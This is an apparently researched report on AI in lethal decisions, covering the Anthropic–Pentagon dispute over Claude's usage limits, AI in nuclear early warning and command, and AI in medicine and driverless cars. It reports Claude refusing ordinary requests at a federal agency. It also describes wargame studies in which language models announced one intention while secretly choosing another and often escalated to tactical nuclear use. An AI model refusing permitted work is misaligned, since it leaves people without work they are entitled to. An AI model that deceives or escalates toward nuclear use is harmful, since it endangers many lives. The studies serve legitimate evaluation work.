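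Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that testing had not shown Claude to be reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. The company also said that dropping the limits would contradict its values. The Pentagon mainly objected to any supplier having a say in operations. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that officials would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions. Michael's concern was still a practical one, because soldiers under attack cannot wait for a company to respond.

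On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even on civilian work. Formal designations followed in early March. On 4 March, after Hegseth had signed them, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

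### What the courts decided

The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had not given the company a proper chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the designation did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

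The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, in a two-to-one ruling under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that its conduct mattered rather than its reasons. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissent, which argued that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

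The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the appeals court did not read its statute as requiring a bad motive. But the judges did draw different conclusions from similar evidence. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, and on Anthropic's claim that a potential operation would breach its terms. Lin wrote that Claude had refused requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version, and that Anthropic promptly worked to fix the problem. Lin also wrote that, when someone at Anthropic questioned Claude's use in an operation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The appeals court asked only whether the Pentagon's fear was reasonable, not whether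 it was correct, which would be harder to show. Neither court decided whether armies should use fully autonomous weapons.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed similar panel rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. Other federal agencies may still use it.

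According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael said on television on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk and that its terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development. The prohibitions he described are much broader than the two restrictions described in Lin's order. The military had used Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed.

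### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. After employees protested against its work on Project Maven, Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025. In April 2026, press reports revealed Google's agreement on classified work.

| Company | General permission | Autonomous weapons |
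|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (offer the Pentagon rejected) | Most uses | Prohibited |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | Claude's rival may not direct them independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Google (as reported) | Any lawful government purpose | Not intended for use without appropriate human oversight and control |

The effect of OpenAI's clause, which seems close to Anthropic's, depends on what Pentagon policy requires. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each strike, so the clause adds little to the limits the Pentagon already had. OpenAI has said that the contract refers to the policies in force when the parties signed it, so a looser directive would not loosen the contract. It also said that it would run its models only in the cloud, keep control of its safety software and involve its own staff. Amodei, a competitor, called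 the safety arrangements "safety theater" in a message to his employees. Cloud-only use makes it difficult to run the model in a drone that must work without a radio link, but it would not prevent a connected system from using the model to choose targets.

Google's reported wording is even weaker, because "not intended" describes a purpose and may not create an enforceable duty. The agreement also reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful government operations.

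### Who should set the limits

One argument for limits set by suppliers is that the law leaves a gap. No treaty bans autonomous weapons as such, and a defence secretary can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. Another is that a supplier may know better than its customer where its product fails. Aircraft manufacturers specify maximum speeds without being accused of directing the air force, and Anthropic's warning about reliability was partly a technical limit of the same kind. But a maximum speed is based on measurements, and Anthropic's restriction would have been easier to defend as a safety limit if the contract had named a test that Claude could pass to have it lifted, particularly since AI models have improved considerably since the talks.

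The company also appeals to its values. These justify refusing to sell, as a printer may refuse to print a pamphlet, but they give the company no authority to decide how a country defends itself. Voters cannot remove a chief executive, who may also lack the secret intelligence needed to judge an operation. An army that depends on one supplier would have reason to worry if that supplier could add restrictions later. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, warned the appeals court of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

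For software already installed, this danger was smaller than the Pentagon suggested. According to Lin's order, once Claude was running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic could not alter it, switch it off or see what the military asked it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also tested each new model before approving it. They might have missed a refusal that appeared only in unusual circumstances, which is a good reason to keep a second supplier.

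The democratic argument therefore supports the Pentagon's right to buy from another supplier, which Lin explicitly recognised, but gives much less support to barring contractors from doing civilian business with Anthropic. It also applies to the Pentagon itself, because an appointed official set the "any lawful use" rule by memorandum, without a vote in Congress.

Suppliers' limits are also a weak way to protect civilians. Once Anthropic refused, the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's terms did not restrict using Claude to help people choose targets, which is the main way armies use language models in strikes today. An act of Congress could cover every supplier and both kinds of use, and the legislators who wrote it would answer to voters.

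## Decisions to launch nuclear weapons

Governments cannot agree on whether a drone may choose its own targets, but they have found it easier to agree on human control of nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use them, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). But most of these promises cover only the decision itself, not the reports from other people and machines that a leader relies on to make it.

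### From warning to launch

US satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines, and radars then track the missile. Officers judge whether the warning is credible, and advisers brief the president, who alone can order a nuclear strike. Launch crews check that the order is genuine and carry it out. A missile fired from Russia would arrive in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast much sooner. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president would have six minutes to decide how to respond.

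AI could enter at almost every step without ever "pressing the button".

| Step | What AI could do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Filter out objects that are not missiles | It reports a missile that does not exist, or dismisses a real one |
| Assessment | Compare the signal with past launches and other intelligence | It treats a test or an accident as an attack |
| Advice | Summarise the situation and rank the options | It leaves out a doubt, or the option of waiting |
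| Order | Nothing, if governments keep their promises | The leader relies on a wrong assessment |
| Launch | Check and pass on the order | It accepts a forged order |

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. In 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss.

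Suppose such a system misclassifies a missile test as an attack. Its report to the president gives a high confidence level and lists three ways to retaliate, but does not list waiting as an option. The president picks one of the three. This keeps the promise of human control because a human made the decision, but the president had little more to go on than an officer who approves a target from a name and a score. Automation bias would also make the president less likely to question the assessment. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) adds that current systems could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information.

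Keeping AI out of the early steps might not be safer. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip made American warning displays show large numbers of Soviet missiles that did not exist. Agahi points out that AI could recognise unusual sensor readings and trace a warning to broken equipment. Faster analysis could also give a president more time to think, provided the armed forces did not use the minutes saved to demand a faster decision.

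### The false alarm of 26 September 1983

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at a warning centre near Moscow when its computers reported that the United States had launched five Minuteman missiles. Petrov thought an effective first strike would need far more than five, according to RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, which summarises a journal article by the political scientist Nathan Orlando. He also knew that the satellite system was new, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. By his own account, he told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for the heat of missile engines.

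The computers had matched a pattern of light to a missile launch, but Petrov also considered whether the United States would start a nuclear war this way, which no sensor could measure. Political knowledge also helped in an earlier false alarm. On 5 October 1960, a radar station in Greenland picked up its own signals bouncing off the rising Moon and warned of a Soviet missile attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time, which made an attack on the United States unlikely.

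Petrov's case is good evidence that human judgement can correct a machine, but it does not show how often people would do so. Petrov later said he had been only about half sure, and that a different officer might have passed the warning on. Orlando thinks Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch. That is speculation, since they could have doubted the warning or waited for the radars.

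A computer might also have made Petrov's judgement. A programmer could tell it to distrust any attack of only five missiles, and a current AI model could probably produce the same argument unprompted. Both such a rule and a person who reasoned as Petrov did might fail if an enemy began with a few missiles aimed at the leadership. No country has faced a real nuclear missile attack, so nobody knows how often people would dismiss a true warning.

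### How often an alarm would be real

Nuclear warning systems have the same problem as the Patriot batteries in Iraq, but real attacks are far rarer. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million and that the system detects 99 per cent of attacks. Suppose also that it gives a false alarm on one in 10,000 days without an attack, or about once every 27 years.

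Over a million days, there would be on average one attack, which the system would almost certainly detect, and about 100 false alarms. The chance that any particular alarm is real is therefore:

(0.000001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.999999 × 0.0001) ≈ 1%

A leader told only that the system was "99 per cent accurate" might conclude almost the opposite. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

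| Situation | Chance of attack that day | Chance of a false alarm that day | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| Ordinary day, with better software | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| Severe crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| Ordinary day, two independent systems agree | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 99% |

Software that cut false alarms by 90% would be a great improvement, but ten out of eleven alarms would still be false. A second system helps far more if it is independent of the first. The United States looks for confirmation from both satellites and radars, but if one AI program processed the data from both, the two confirmations would no longer be independent. A military that wants the benefits of AI should therefore keep at least two separate systems for turning sensor data into an assessment.

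The crisis row shows why the calculation cannot replace judgement. The same alarm is much more likely to be real in a crisis than on an ordinary day, because an attack was already more likely before it sounded. Nobody can measure that prior likelihood, so leaders have to estimate it from what they know of the other side. Petrov's alarm came less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, when Soviet relations with Washington were very bad.

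### What governments have promised

The existing commitments cover different parts of the chain.

| Commitment | What humans are to control | Form |
|---|---|---|
| United States, United Kingdom and France, 2022 | All actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Political statement |
| United States and China, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Understanding between leaders |
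| US Congress, December 2024 | The actions that carry out a president's decision | Statement of policy in a defence act |
| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Non-binding resolution |
| India, October 2026 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Statement to a UN committee |

Britain, France and the United States have made the broadest promise of any nuclear-armed states. They set it out in a paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States included a similar promise in its Nuclear Posture Review that October. The three governments repeated it in October 2025, after the change of administration in Washington, in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025). The word "informing" suggests that the promise covers warning and advice as well as the order. But the governments did not specify which actions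 are "critical", and human "involvement" could mean no more than an officer watching a screen.

President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had not made such a commitment jointly with the United States before, but the understanding leaves both countries free to automate everything that leads up to the decision. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former US arms control officials, treats it as only a starting point.

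American law adds little. A bill introduced in 2023 would have barred federal spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it. The defence act for 2025 instead states a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including checks that an order is authentic and the principle that humans must act to carry out a president's decision. The policy does not mention the use of AI for early warning or advice.

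Russia is among the seven states that Jensen and colleagues count, but it also inherited Perimeter, the best-known system for partly automating retaliation. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, in the 1980s. According to most accounts, leaders could activate it in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, it would pass the authority to launch to a small crew in a bunker. People would still have carried out the launch, but leaders would have approved it before they knew what would happen.

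Perimeter may have made a hasty launch less likely, because leaders who were sure of retaliation could wait to see whether a warning was real. Orlando describes a similar argument that, with an AI version, retaliation would go ahead even if part of the command system failed. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that automation could make nuclear threats more effective. Its survey experiments suggest that a threat may be more credible if humans have less chance to back down. But having less chance to back down would also make a false alarm more dangerous. A country with missile submarines hidden at sea can also expect to retaliate after an attack without automation.

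### The vote on the General Assembly's resolution

Guterres's demand that humans make any decision to use nuclear weapons covers only the order to use them. Mexico proposed a broader resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025. It demands "human control and oversight" over the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications, and urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies under which such systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves.

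The First Committee had approved the draft by 115 votes to eight, with 44 abstentions (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The full Assembly voted 118 to nine in favour, again with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea. The other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (RSIS, 2026) notes that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, which was not among the nine opponents, must have abstained.

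France, speaking also for the United States and the United Kingdom, objected that the text did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits. The resolution does mention benefits, but mainly for verifying disarmament and reducing risk. Australia made a similar criticism but voted in favour. The objection therefore does not fully explain why the three countries voted against a text whose central demand closely resembles their own promise. They may also have disliked being asked to publish their policies, though they did not give that as a reason.

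Russia's reasons were broader. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate called the resolution premature because states share no definition of AI or of human control. He also wanted the subject discussed within wider talks on strategic stability, mainly among states with nuclear weapons. The long dispute in Geneva over "control" and "judgement" supports his point about definitions, but the United States and China have shown that states can agree that a person must give the launch order without defining AI.

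Progress in 2026 consisted mostly of statements. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended in May without consensus (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026). On 19 October, India told the First Committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026).

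On 4 December the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026) reports that they warned specifically about AI in command and early-warning systems, but that all nine nuclear-armed states had stayed away from the conference. Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements must now turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. One such safeguard would be two separate assessment routes, which governments could adopt without revealing how their warning systems work.

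### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested what language models would advise or do in a nuclear crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides secretly chose an action from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they intended to do, which did not have to match the action they chose.

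Both sides made nuclear threats or preparations in 95 per cent of the games. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately, in one game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice through random accidents, which Payne had programmed to replace a chosen action with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 had already chosen a final nuclear warning in one of those games and a wider nuclear campaign in the other.

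Jensen and colleagues found much more restraint. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the country the model was advising. They asked every version five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent.

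The two studies measured different things, which explains some of the gap. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If the turns were independent, a model with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 28 per cent of such games (1 − 0.98^16). That is far below the rates Payne observed, so the setting probably mattered too. His models faced an opponent that kept escalating, in a contest that one side had to win, while Jensen's models answered a single multiple-choice question.

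Inconsistency may be a bigger problem than aggression in an AI adviser. In Jensen's study, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others. Some of this variation came from the test itself, which changed the order of the options each time and used a setting that makes answers more random. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in these scenarios, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

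Models' answers also varied with the country they were advising. They chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. This difference is not necessarily bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

Neither study compared the models with people facing the same choices, so neither shows that a model would be more dangerous than a human adviser. An earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts'. Developers have since replaced the models in all three studies with stronger ones, which may behave differently.

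The results are also a poor guide to what a military system would do, since it would have its own instructions, data and tools. They are most useful as a reason to test the exact system that will brief a leader before anyone relies on its advice, by running the same crisis many times with small changes.

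## Medicine, driving and other civilian uses

An AI system can also cause a death that nobody intended. Hospital software may rank a patient with a heart attack too low in the emergency queue, and a driverless car may fail to detect a cyclist. Governments agree less about whether a person must make these decisions than about whether a person must make the decision to use nuclear weapons, and some already allow cars to operate without a human driver.

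### Intended killing, scarce care and accidents

A commander who orders a strike on enemy soldiers intends to kill or disable them. Hospital staff with one intensive-care bed and two patients choose who gets the better chance of living, but would save both if they could. Car designers accept that a few of many millions of journeys will end in a crash and try to keep that number low, without choosing between particular people. Commanders take risks of this kind too, since the proportionality rule permits some attacks that they expect to kill civilians.

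Waiting for a human decision is also riskier in medicine, where a patient may die while a doctor confirms a diagnosis, than in war, where the people in a target area usually survive if a commander holds back a strike. The argument from dignity is weaker as well, because when a car brakes too late, its software has failed to detect the cyclist but has not selected her as someone to kill.

The argument has more force when software ranks people for scarce care. Since 2018 the United Kingdom has offered most livers from brain-dead donors according to a computed score, which estimates how much longer each patient would live with the liver than without it. The score counts only the next five years, so a 25-year-old who might gain 40 years is credited with at most five. A surgeon can decline an offer on a patient's behalf, but requiring surgeons to approve each match would not correct the formula.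 The five-year limit, which people set once for all patients, was the decision that most needed human judgement.

UN texts do not draw these distinctions clearly. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, came closest to a general rule in its 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which says that "as a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems". The recommendation is not binding and does not define such decisions. Guterres's 2025 demands concerned the use of force, and when he extended the principle in July 2026 he named healthcare but not driving. By contrast, a UN treaty allows automated driving. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, but since July 2022 an automated driving system that complies with national rules has satisfied that requirement.

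### European rules on human oversight

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed binding rules. It does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as the text in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024) shows. For civilian systems that the act classes as high-risk, Article 14 requires a design that people can effectively oversee. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseer must be able to:

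- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That rule does not apply in policing and border control if it is disproportionate under the law.

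*Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) criticises the act for concentrating on the companies that provide the systems and not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a nurse with forty people in the waiting room may know about automation bias and still accept the software's ranking. Regulators will also struggle to check compliance, because no clear standard defines when oversight is "effective", as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out. Planting errors in the software's output could test whether hospital staff catch them, as it can for officers who approve targets.

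These duties have not started. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| System | Does Article 14 apply directly? | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Software that ranks emergency patients or emergency calls | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in a medical device that needs outside certification | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
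| Driverless car | No, but vehicle law is to adopt similar requirements | None in the AI Act |
| Software used only by the military | No | None |

The first row comes from the list of uses in Statewatch's *Annex I*, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms the date for medical devices. Systems already on the market by these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private clinic could therefore keep using an old diagnostic program for years without Article 14 applying, though medical device law would still apply.

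Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law, with tighter limits on health data. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

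Having a person nominally approve each decision may not be enough to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a German credit agency was making automated decisions when it produced scores that lenders relied on heavily. The same reasoning could apply to a hospital whose staff always follow a score. But the right to contest a decision is more useful to a patient refused rehabilitation than to one who dies waiting to be seen.

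The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention requires oversight suited to the context and risks, but not a human decision in each case. It also requires remedies for human rights violations caused by AI systems. It binds only the states that ratify it, excludes national defence, and lets governments choose how to address the risks from private companies.

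### When an insurer stops paying for care

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old American, broke his leg and ankle in a fall in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealth, stopped paying for his nursing-home care after a few weeks, and his family paid until he died in 2023. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, his estate and other families allege that the company let a program called nH Predict override doctors' judgement. The program estimates how long a patient will need care, and UnitedHealth says it only guides staff.

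The medical news outlet STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the length the program predicted. For a 20-day stay, that is less than five hours. Employees held to that limit formally decided each case but had almost no freedom to disagree with the program, much like officers whose commanders tell them to accept a target list.

The program's true error rate could be much lower than the lawsuit claims. The families put it at more than 90 per cent because, they say, that is how often patients who appealed won. But they also say that only about 0.2 per cent of refused patients appealed, and patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The same figures imply that hardly anyone got a second review.

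In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but let the contract claims proceed. The insurance documents had said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the families could argue that UnitedHealth broke its promise if software made them. The judge did not decide whether UnitedHealth had broken that promise. Since January 2025, California has required by law that a doctor or another qualified health professional make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary.

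### Microsoft's diagnostic study

Insurers may use software to save money, but the main reason to use it in diagnosis is that it may be right more often. In October 2026 Microsoft AI published "Building Medical Superintelligence", about a study in *Science* of its system MAI-DxO. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the research, describes how the researchers turned 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. In each one, a doctor or AI system chose which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis.

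MAI-DxO was right in 83.2 per cent of these cases and generalist physicians in 36.1 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. In 325 more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80.3 and 46.8 per cent. The physicians in this published study could consult reference materials, and MAI-DxO was about 2.3 times as accurate as they were in the first set of cases. In the 2025 version, the physicians could not consult reference materials, and MAI-DxO was four times as accurate as they were.

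Much of the accuracy came from the underlying language model. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that GPT-5 with a short prompt scored 78.9 per cent on the hard cases. Microsoft's system, which coordinates several AI agents like a panel of doctors, added about four percentage points and cut the estimated cost of each case by roughly $3,000. It made no significant difference in the emergency cases.

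The physicians worked alone, whereas specialists or teams normally handle cases as hard as the journal's. The result is still good evidence that a generalist facing a puzzling case should consult such a system. It is weaker evidence about who should make the final decision, because the comparison did not include doctors working with the AI. Microsoft plans to test the system at a Boston hospital, where consenting patients will use it alongside ordinary care. Doctors will remain in charge, and researchers will compare the system's advice with their decisions.

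### Whether a doctor improves the result

In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those with only conventional resources scored 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Access to a higher-scoring model therefore did not ensure that doctors used it well.

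In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments from medicine and other fields and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when the people were better than the AI and worsen them when the AI was better.

For example, suppose a doctor reviews an AI system's diagnoses, corrects 40 per cent of the wrong ones and overrules 5 per cent of the right ones.

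| AI accuracy alone | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Correct answers overruled | Accuracy with the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 25 | 67.5% |
| 83% | 68 | about 42 | 86% |
| 98% | 8 | 49 | 94% |

With these rates, the doctor improves overall accuracy when the AI is less than about 89 per cent accurate and reduces it when the AI is more accurate than that. This is because a more accurate AI makes fewer errors for the doctor to correct and gives more right answers that the doctor might wrongly overrule. But the calculation treats all mistakes as equal. A doctor who catches a heart attack the AI missed may save a life, even if wrongly overruling the AI about a few harmless rashes lowers overall accuracy.

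Dividing the task between AI and doctors often works better than having a doctor check everything. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram. The clinics found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual double reading, and radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings. In a 2025 study by OpenAI and the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health, clinicians made their own decisions, and AI software warned some of them of possible mistakes. Those with the software made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors.

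Triage suits a different arrangement, because treating someone too late is much more dangerous than treating someone too early. Suppose nurses miss 34 per cent of urgent patients and software misses 20 per cent, and their errors are independent. If the hospital always uses the more urgent of the two ratings, it misses about 7 per cent. More people would join the urgent queue unnecessarily, so the hospital would need enough staff to see them. In war, by contrast, it is safer to strike only if the human and the software agree.

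People can also lose the skills they need to check an AI if they stop using them. After doctors at four Polish centres began using AI regularly in colonoscopies, the share of their colonoscopies without AI that found precancerous growths fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study was observational, so other changes may explain some of the decline. But a hospital that relies on doctors to notice when the software fails should have them practise without it.

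### Driverless cars

A driverless taxi makes life-and-death decisions that nobody could approve in time. At 48 kilometres an hour, it has just over a second to respond if a child runs out 15 metres ahead. Waymo, the largest American operator, employs people who can advise a car remotely, such as when something blocks the road, but the car does the driving.

The evidence for accepting this is strong. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (*Fortune*, November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June. Waymo's cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, so putting a person back in control of every car would probably injure more people.

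The figures are less conclusive about deaths. US traffic kills about 1.2 people per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, about three people would die over the distance Waymo analysed, so a difference of one or two deaths could be chance. The record also covers only the places where Waymo operates, so it does not show how its cars would perform on an icy mountain road.

Regulators control the fleet rather than each decision a car makes. California's motor vehicle department issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and public use, and it can restrict where the cars go. On 11 November 2026 the state barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued on city streets,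 where it was giving more than half a million rides a week.

A permit also gives regulators a way to punish concealment. In October 2023 a car driven by a person hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because the company had misrepresented safety information. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi work in 2024.

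Recalls address software errors shared by every car in a fleet. In 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses, and that December the company recalled about 3,000 vehicles to update their software. A company may issue a recall before it has a fix. *Carscoops* reported in November 2026 that Waymo had issued two more recalls on the same day, one of which had no fix yet.

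EU law takes a similar approach. Squire Patton Boggs' *AI Act and the Auto Sector* explains that an authority must approve vehicles against safety and environmental rules before they go on sale. This approval leaves open what a car should do if it cannot avoid hitting someone. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving forbids the software to weigh one life against another by personal characteristics such as age or sex. Such a choice is extremely rare, but software that made it would be choosing a victim by something like a target profile.

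### Which military controls carry over

| Part of military control | Medicine | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| Review and realistic testing before use | Yes, through device approval and trials | Yes, through permits and vehicle approval |
| Limits on where and when the system operates | Yes, to the kinds of patients and conditions it was tested on | Yes, to approved roads, areas and weather |
| A person's approval of each decision | Only where there is time and the person improves the result | No |
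| Power to stop the system | Yes, and staff need another way to provide care | Yes, for one car or the whole fleet |
| Accountability afterwards | Yes, for the hospital, insurer and supplier as well as the doctor | Yes, mainly for the company |
| Ban on selecting people by profile | No, because treatment depends on personal characteristics | Yes, for choosing whom to hit |

Stopping a civilian system needs more planning than stopping most weapons. A munition can disarm itself, but a car that stops on a railway crossing is in more danger than one that keeps moving, and a hospital that switches off its triage software still has to prioritise its patients. Article 14 addresses this by requiring the system to stop "in a safe state".

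A good civilian safety record is also a poor guide to how a weapon will behave. Waymo's cars drive the same cities every day, and nobody is systematically trying to deceive them or cut them off from their operator. Regulators receive crash reports and can suspend the service while engineers find the fault. An army often keeps its errors secret and may not be able to stop using a weapon while it investigates.
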